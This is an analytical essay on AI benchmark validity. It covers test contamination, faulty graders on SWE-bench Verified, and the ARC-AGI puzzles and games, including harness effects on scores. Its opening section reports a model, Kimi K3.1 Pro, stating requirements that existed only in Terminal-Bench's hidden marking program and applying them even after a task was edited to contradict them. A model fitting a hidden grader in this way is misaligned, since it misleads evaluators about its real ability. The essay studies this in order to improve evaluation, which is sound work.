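A system may have learned how a practical test, such as writing a program, is marked without ever having seen a sample solution. On 3 November 2026, R40 Research reported signs of this in Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench, which tests how well AI agents carry out tasks on a computer. In 23.3 per cent of its attempts, the model's output included a requirement that existed only in the hidden marking program, and the model treated it as part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did this in none of its attempts.

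Qin and colleagues repeated the probe on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in two ways. In one, the model worked on each task normally, and another language model checked its reasoning for rules the first model could not have read in the instructions or found while working. In the other, they wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning so that it would list its instructions, then checked the list.

| Tasks on which the model stated a hidden rule | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
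|---|---|---|
| While solving the task | 9 of 63 (14.3%) | 1 of 63 (1.6%) |
| When listing its instructions | 34 of 66 (51.5%) | 6 of 66 (9.1%) |

In one task, K3.1 Pro had to write a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions gave no vocal ranges, but the model listed all four ranges that the marking program used. In another task, it considered applying an extra correction to a measurement of radioactivity in food, but decided against it because it wrongly believed the instructions ruled it out. Its answer without the correction fell within the range that the hidden test accepted.

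A model can sometimes guess a hidden rule without having seen the marking program. Music textbooks give standard ranges for soprano, alto, tenor and bass voices, for example, so a model trained on them might produce sensible ranges. A model may also make up instructions when asked to list them. K3's 9.1 per cent roughly indicates how often this happens, although K3.1 Pro might be better at guessing. R40's most convincing test addresses this objection by editing a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule. K3.1 Pro still applied the old rule, whereas a model guessing from the task would be expected to follow the edited version.

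The marking program can also be part of the problem. *Relic* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, distinguishes hidden test cases from hidden requirements. If a task says that a program must read any valid file in JSON, a common data format, the tester may fairly use an unseen JSON file. If the task mentions only JSON and CSV files but the tester also tries YAML, the tester has added a hidden requirement. A system that has not seen the marking program may fail such a test, while one that has seen it passes.

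OpenAI ran into both problems with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks that it had helped create. In February 2026, it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers stop too. It gave two reasons, which are easy to confuse because both concern what the tests measure.

The first was that many of the tests were faulty. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently, and they found serious problems in 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests required details of the original repair that the task description didn't mention, and others checked for features that weren't part of the described task. These faults are unrelated to training data, and they make scores too low for systems that weren't trained on the test.

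The other reason was contamination, which makes scores too high. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original repair or specific details for at least some tasks. This is unsurprising, because the repairs came from public software projects.

The two problems make each other worse. In one task, the tests required a new setting whose name the description did not give. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it recalled the name from the software's release notes. If all the faulty tasks that OpenAI found were impossible without inside knowledge, a system without that knowledge could not score above about 84 per cent, and a higher score would be evidence of familiarity with the benchmark rather than skill. The tests that Yu and colleagues found too lenient also raised scores, for reasons unrelated to either problem.

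An auditor therefore needs to check the marking before drawing conclusions from a score, and can start by running the official solutions through it. When Schaeffer and colleagues did this with a widely used program for marking MATH, it accepted only about 70 per cent of the correct solutions. They worked with its developers to repair it.

### How much exposure raises a score

Finding contamination does not show how much it raised a model's score. The only way to measure this directly is to train two models that differ only in whether they saw the test. Few people can afford to do this with large models, so the evidence comes from small models and from short periods of extra training.

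In the MATH experiment, training on copies of the test problems helped models only with those exact problems. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems but kept the numbers, or changed only the numbers, the gain disappeared, even for models trained on 316 copies.

Fresh text was one of several things that weakened the effect of the copies. When the researchers added more of it, contaminated models predicted the test less well. For the largest model, 100 copies of the test made up about 2 per cent of its training text. The same number of copies should therefore matter less in a very large training set. But larger models also gained more from a given number of copies, so these figures don't simply scale up to a model like ERNIE, which trained on 33.5 trillion tokens.

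The length of the solution mattered too. To recite a solution, a model has to get every token right, or at least not stray far. A model with a 99 per cent chance of getting each token right will recite a 100-token solution 37 per cent of the time, but a 400-token solution only about 2 per cent of the time.

Testers can make a model more likely to stray from a memorized solution by raising the *temperature*, a setting that controls how often the model picks something other than its most probable next token. Raising it from 0 to 1 halved the scores of models that had seen at most 10 copies of the test, and cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. A steep drop could therefore be a sign of contamination, but these models were tiny, and a larger one may have memorized a solution so well that a little randomness doesn't change its answer.

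Exposure can also raise accuracy on new items, as it did on MuSR. Spiesberger and colleagues ran the same experiment on MBPP and ZebraLogic. The table shows the change in Olmo 3's accuracy on all three benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Benchmark and training | Half it trained on | Other half |
|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 |
| MuSR, reworded | +19.7 to +21.5 | +20.0 to +21.9 |
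| MBPP, exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 |
| MBPP, reworded | +8.7 | +7.2 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 |
| ZebraLogic, reworded | −8.9 to +2.3 | −8.5 to −0.1 |

Rewording made no real difference on MuSR. On MBPP, exact copies were better for tasks the model had seen, and reworded copies were better for tasks it hadn't. On ZebraLogic, reworded puzzles were useless or harmful, but these figures are the least reliable because Olmo 3 had trained on about half of that test before the experiment.

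Training on the reworded MBPP tasks also raised Olmo 3's score on HumanEval, from 55.3 to 67.0 per cent, so the model seems to have learnt something about programming in general. A score that rises for this reason isn't misleading, and marking every duplicated MBPP task wrong would understate the model's skill.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether exposure helps with unseen problems. The most likely explanation is that the MATH models were too small to do competition mathematics at all, so they could only repeat memorized answers. Olmo 3, with 7 billion parameters, could already solve two thirds of the MuSR puzzles and trained on worked reasoning from a much stronger model, so it could learn a method from the examples.

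Spiesberger and colleagues also compared copies with paraphrases at their more realistic rate of 4 in 10,000. On the unseen half of MuSR, the models scored as follows after ten passes through the data:

| Model | Exact copies | Reworded versions |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.2% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 65.6% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 75.0% | 74.7% |

None of these differences between copies and rewordings was statistically significant, including Olmo 3's. Its 11.4-point lead over a model with clean training, on the reworded puzzles, is also less impressive than it looks. The two models were level after five passes, and about 6 points of the later lead came from the clean model getting worse.

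An auditor who finds duplicates can't subtract a standard number of points, since the same treatment added 20 points on one benchmark and none on another. Developers could do better by training a small model with and without the duplicates and reporting the difference for that benchmark. An outsider who can't do this should report both the original score and the score on unaffected items, along with the number of items used for each.

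## A full trial of the idea: the ARC-AGI tests, 2019 to 2026

In 2019, François Chollet published a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus alongside his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. The set, now known as ARC-AGI-1, is the first of three versions. Chollet and Mike Knoop later founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains the tests, checks companies' scores and has run a contest with large prizes every year since 2024. Developers have therefore had seven years and many reasons to prepare for tests that were meant to make preparation impossible.

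### Puzzles with a hidden rule

Each task in versions 1 and 2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The second grid in each pair follows from the first by a rule, which the solver has to work out and apply to a new grid. The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and a language model receives them as numbers, one for each colour. In this invented task, 0 is a blank cell and a slash starts a new row:

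| | First grid | Second grid |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 000 / 300 / 000 | 000 / 333 / 000 |
| Example 2 | 060 / 000 / 000 | 666 / 000 / 000 |
| Test | 000 / 003 / 600 | ? |

The rule is that a coloured cell fills its row, so the answer is 000 / 333 / 666. Every real task has its own rule, so memorising the answers to old tasks doesn't help. Solvers need only basic ideas such as objects, rows and symmetry.

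*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report on the third version, also covers the history of the first two. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a version 1 task. In a 2020 contest, the winning program solved about 20 per cent of the private tasks by trying combinations of hand-written operations. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), said language models had gone from 0 per cent with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 per cent with GPT-4o in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing.

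Chollet disclosed that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training tasks. He still thought the model had shown a new ability to adapt, because the score came from private tasks. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), there were 100 of these tasks, intended to reveal overfitting.

Version 2 followed in March 2025. Its grids look the same, but the rules combine several steps, and people take about 300 seconds per task. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered that year's contest and that the best score was 24 per cent, at 20 cents per task. The winning team, from the chip company NVIDIA, had openly trained a small language model on generated look-alike tasks, which the rules allowed.

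### Signs that models had learned the format

When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on version 2, the model's reasoning included the words "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." People see the test's grids in colour, with green for 3 and magenta for 6, but the model had received only numbers, and its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. It must have learned the colour code in training and recognised the test from the layout of the grids.

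This is strong evidence that Gemini had trained on ARC material, but weak evidence about how much that helped. The public tasks have been online since 2019, and a model could learn the colour code from them or from articles about them. Nothing about the incident suggests the private tasks had leaked.

In the *ARC-AGI-3* report, the foundation says it believes leading models had also trained on many tasks resembling those in the tests, whether or not their developers intended it. A developer can ask a model to invent tasks in the same style, solve them, and check the solutions with a program. The model then trains on the reasoning that led to correct solutions. Repeating this cycle could produce millions of tasks. Because the private tasks in versions 1 and 2 resembled the public ones, a model trained on that many would already have seen tasks similar to most of the private ones. The colour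 code is the only evidence the foundation gives for this suspicion.

A system can apparently solve about a third of version 2 without general competence. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network that searches for short rules that fit the examples. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public evaluation tasks, using 30 seconds of processor time on each. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions a model trained from scratch that scored 35.69 per cent on the latest contest's public leaderboard. With only 76 million parameters, that model is too small to store much knowledge about anything else.

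### Games without instructions

Version 3, which the foundation released in late March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Each turn, the player presses one of five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell, though not every game allows all of these. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help.

Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Suppose one key moves a white square to the right. The square bumps into a blue bar and turns blue, and a blue wall farther along disappears. The player might guess that the square can remove any wall that matches its colour, and that the box behind the last wall is the goal. In the next level, a second key turns out to rotate the bars. Real games similarly introduce the basics in the first level and combine several ideas in later ones.

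The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also ran programs that pressed keys at random. A level was acceptable if random play solved it no more than once in 10,000 attempts. They were more lenient with first levels, and in one public game random play wins the first level once in 355 attempts.

Version 3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing companies' models, and 55 fully private ones for the contest. That is more than four private games for every public one, whereas version 2 had about ten public tasks for every private one. The private games are harder and mostly use mechanics that don't appear in the public games. The foundation chose this design to counter look-alike training, since practising on variants of the public games should help much less.

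The foundation excludes scores on the public games from its official leaderboard. To show how little such a score can mean, it released a program that gets 100 per cent on all 25 games by replaying moves people had made.

To keep the games distinct, the designers compared the programs that solve them. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than the two separate solutions combined. Suppose each separate solution has 200 lines. If one 200-line program solves both games, the second game adds nothing new, so the games are too similar. If the solutions have 150 lines in common, a joint program needs 150 + 50 + 50 = 250 lines. That is only 37.5 per cent shorter than 400, so the games count as distinct.

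The check therefore removes near duplicates but allows games that share three quarters of their logic. It depends on someone finding the short joint program, and it compares the games only with one another, not with games a developer might generate for training.

### What "humans can solve 100%" means

The foundation often says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. By this it means that ten people tried each game and at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. This doesn't mean that a typical person can finish every game, or that any one person has. In some games, eight of the ten players may have failed, although in many, six or more succeeded.

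The figure also follows from how the foundation chose the games. It tested 414 candidate games and sent back any that fewer than two people had solved, so humans were bound to "solve 100%" of the 135 games in the final sets. This is a sensible way to exclude impossible games, but it sets no standard for a single player. If someone had a 60 per cent chance of finishing each game, and the results were independent, their chance of finishing all 55 semi-private games would be 0.6<sup>55</sup>, or less than one in a trillion.

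The players were 486 members of the public, tested in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved, and tried about nine games each. The foundation excluded people who rushed through the games without trying. Excluding them is reasonable when testing whether a game is solvable, but it makes the human results slightly better than they would be if everyone were counted.

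### Scoring by number of actions

A player's score depends on how many actions it needs, compared with people. For each level, the human baseline h is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. (With four finishers, it is the third-best result.) If a system completes the level in a actions, its score for the level is:

level score = (h / a)<sup>2</sup>

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last has a weight of 5. Here is an invented result for such a game:

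| Level | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 2 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 1.00 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 7.03 and the weights add up to 15, so the system scores 7.03 / 15, or about 47 per cent, for the game. The total score is the average over all games.

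Two limits stop a system from making up for failures with very fast wins. The ratio h / a can't exceed 1.15, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the system finished, which is 10 / 15 here. To save money, the foundation also ends a run once the system has used five times the human number of actions on a level. This barely lowers the system's score, because a level completed at that speed would score only 4 per cent.

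A system can score below 1 per cent even if it finishes the easy first level of every game, as long as it does so slowly. For example, a system that finishes only the first of five levels, in four times as many actions as people need, gets (1/4)<sup>2</sup> × 1/15, or about 0.4 per cent. Squaring the ratio of human actions to system actions can also make a rise look bigger than it is. If two systems finish every level, one with 3.6 times as many actions as the human baseline and the other with 1.26 times as many, the first scores about 8 per cent and the second about 63 per cent.

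A score of 100 per cent is well above what most people achieve, because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed to complete the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

### From below 1 per cent to 100

At the release in March, the best result was 0.5 per cent, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, also stayed below 1 per cent. The foundation studied 160 of their runs and, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, found three recurring kinds of mistake. Scores then rose very quickly. The table shows the main official results, except for the two July results on the public games, which come from OpenAI:

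| Date in 2026 | System | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | Standard | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's | 38.3% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider's adapter | 99.9% |
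| By 4 December | Gemini 4 Argon | Semi-private | Standard | 49.8% |
| By 4 December | Gemini 4 Argon | Semi-private | Provider's adapter | 97.5% |
| By 4 December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 70.3% |
| By 4 December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | Provider's adapter | 100% |
| By 4 December | Claude Fable 5.2 | Semi-private | Standard | 81.2% |

Faisal reports the figures the foundation announced with the contest results on 4 December. In mid-November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) had already described GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model to achieve the perfect score.

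Version 1 had lasted five years before o3's result. The best score on version 3 rose from 0.5 to 99.9 per cent in a little over five months.

The most widely shared comparison in September was between GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the two models had used different harnesses. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

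### What each harness lets a model remember

A model playing one of these games may have to take hundreds of actions, and it needs to retain what it has learned about the rules. The harness controls what it can retain. At launch, the foundation instructed every model only that it was playing a game and should try to win. On each turn, the model could see what it had written in its previous reply.

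In July, OpenAI argued that this arrangement had greatly understated GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. The company's models reason privately before they reply, and the harness discarded that reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and discoveries behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, which is enough for only about 42 pictures of the board at one character per cell.

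OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the private reasoning and replaced deletion with *compaction*, which summarises a conversation that has grown too long. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while its written output fell to about a sixth of what it had been. OpenAI uses the same two settings in its own products and trains its models to work with them.

By September, the foundation was reporting results under two conditions, which ARC Prize defines in its testing policy. The *standard harness* gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The *provider adapter* uses the company's own memory features, including preserved reasoning that outsiders can't read. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls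 how much the model thinks:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

More reasoning made the runs cheaper, because Astra then needed fewer actions. With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly affected the score. Constantin reports that Astra got 96.7 per cent even with effort set to "none". When scores are this high, the test can no longer be used to distinguish strong settings from weak ones, and a difference between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent is very little evidence that one setting is better.

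Constantin's headline goes too far in crediting the harness instead of the model. The adapter acts as a memory, storing and summarising Astra's own reasoning, and OpenAI's description of these settings includes no advice about the games.

But the foundation had good reason to distrust harnesses. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build some around three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0 per cent with or without it. The harness's strategies evidently suited only some games, whereas the adapter worked on nearly every semi-private game.

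The standard harness also measures how well a model plays when it has to write its own notes. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 81.2 per cent shows that good notes can be enough for most levels. But a low score can mean either that a model is bad at discovering rules or merely that it is used to a different kind of memory. The mistakes in the foundation's study of GPT-5.5 could also have either cause. OpenAI found similar confusion in Sol's runs and traced much of it to the harness.

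### Why the scores rose

The harness accounts for part of the rise. At maximum effort, the adapter added 36 points to GPT-6 Astra's score without changing the model. Harnesses can have even larger effects on the public games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues built a harness called Schema, described in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and plan with it. Using Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, they reached 98.98 per cent. They reran every game that scored below 80 with a second model and kept the higher score, so some of that result comes from selecting the better run. They had also been able to study the public games while building the harness.

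Scores with the standard harness rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent between July and September, so a better harness can't explain the rise. Either the models had become better at adapting to new games, or they had practised on similar ones, or both.

There is good evidence of better adaptation. The semi-private games were hidden, and their mechanics differed from those of the public games. According to ARC Prize, Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96 per cent of levels, which rules out blind trial and error. It also kept compact notes in its own shorthand. The foundation published one of these notes, which *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces. It begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1", which gives the level, the direction of a rotating hub and the lengths of some moving parts. Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, called the system impressive and was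 delighted that it built symbolic models of the games. He thought the main unknown was how robust that ability is.

Even so, a system that had practised on thousands of similar games would probably be efficient too, because it would try the usual mechanics first and recognise a likely goal sooner. Efficient play is therefore much better evidence that a system isn't guessing than that it hasn't trained on similar games.

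Results on unrelated games are more helpful. In Li and colleagues' text games with hidden rules, which look nothing like coloured grids, GPT-6 Astra scored 19 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol with the same harness. Practice on ARC-style games is unlikely to explain that gain. The gain on ARC-AGI-3 was 55 points, but the two scales are too different to attribute the extra 36 points to training on similar games. Faisal reports that the organisers also pointed to mathematics, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. They think such work relies on the same abilities as the games: finding goals, planning, remembering and exploring. Nobody could have trained a model on that proof beforehand. But mathematics and games both allow exact checking, and Marcus expects the models to have far more trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

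The evidence for look-alike training is mostly circumstantial. The format became public in July 2025, when the foundation released three games for a preview contest, and developers have since been able to study all 25 public games. A program can check whether a player has won, so companies could generate and solve practice games much as the foundation thinks they did with the grid puzzles. OpenAI was paying attention to the test by July 2026. These conditions would make look-alike training easy and tempting, but they don't show that anyone did it.

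Companies disclose very little about whether they prepared their models for these tests. OpenAI let Chollet say that it had trained o3 on the public tasks of version 1. In its July 2026 article, the company explained its memory settings in detail but did not say whether it trained its models on games of this kind. Marcus complained after Astra's launch that outsiders knew little about how the system worked. So anyone using these scores as evidence of general competence has to guess how likely it is that the developers prepared for the test.

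The foundation could make my reading easier to check by running GPT-6.2 Astra on hidden games with a different interface, such as sound or text, before announcing the format. It could also train a small open model on generated games and measure how much its score rises on the private ones. The companies' silence would matter a great deal if practice added 40 points, but hardly at all if it added two.

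ARC Prize accepts donations from AI laboratories whose models it tests, which gives it some reason to avoid offending them. It says that the donations don't influence its testing, and it did publish the much lower standard score next to the one OpenAI preferred. On the other hand, OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying that the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". Constantin notes that the foundation was not claiming that Astra was a general intelligence.

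### What the open-source entrants built

The contest is a cleaner test in some ways. Entrants must publish their methods to win prize money, and their systems run without internet access, so the fully private games never reach a company's servers. But entrants can design their systems for the games, so the contest measures what preparation can achieve.

A plainly narrow system won the 2025 preview. Tufa Labs entered a small neural network that predicted which actions would change the picture. It scored 12.58 per cent on three hidden games, mostly by searching efficiently. Those games were not the final private set, so the score can't be compared directly with later ones.

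By June 2026, the leading entries used language models that anyone can download. The same team won the first milestone prize with The Duck, which runs a model with 27 billion parameters. It turns the board into data that the model can examine by writing short Python programs, and deletes the oldest messages when it runs out of room. ARC Prize reports that tools the team had built by hand made the model play worse. The second and third entries showed pictures of the board to another open model, which replied with its next moves and kept notes on what it had learned. The third had an elaborate system for proposing and comparing moves, but did best with that system switched off. Its author also found that results on the public games did not predict leaderboard scores well, as the designers had intended.

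Tufa Labs later won the final ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 per cent. The $700,000 grand prize for version 3 remains unclaimed. In the separate contest for version 2, Yi-Chia Chen scored 91.25 per cent on the private tasks, compared with 24 per cent for the previous year's winner. Three other teams passed 85 per cent. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports the same score for Chen and calls his award the first ARC-AGI grand prize.

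*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) explains how one of the top systems works. The system uses a model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to run on a single graphics card. In each game, it makes a few moves to test an idea about the rules, then records confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful programs in files it can reread. It scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard in nine hours. For the grid puzzles, several copies of the model independently write and test programs, and another stage revises their answers. This method scored 87.22 per cent.

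Frieder says the system trained on none of the test games. One of his submissions for each contest did use extra training, based on recordings of the system at work. He found that the scores came from many separate improvements rather than a single trick.

Many of the successful methods help a system remember past events. The first-prize paper, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, gives the model a complete record of what it has seen and done, which it can search by writing code. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar approach using a commercial toolkit, and cites research in which searching a log used about a fifth as many billed tokens as specialised harnesses with similar scores. These results support OpenAI's argument that poor memory had been holding models back.

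The contest also makes a company's 70 per cent score weaker evidence of generality, because an open model on modest hardware can reach that score when people build a system around it for these games. The model itself is hardly narrow, since it can write programs and answer questions on most subjects. But the result shows that preparation can make up for a considerable difference in model strength.

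### What version 4 is meant to test

The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will address what the organisers call the "invention gap", using tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation.

Scoring will be harder than in the earlier versions, where a program can check whether a grid puzzle's answer is correct or a game has been won. If the designers already know the idea a task requires, the task tests whether a system can rediscover it, and developers can generate similar tasks for practice. If the designers don't know the idea, they need a way to recognise a good one. A computer can check a new mathematical proof, but there is no comparable check for a new scientific theory or a new kind of game.
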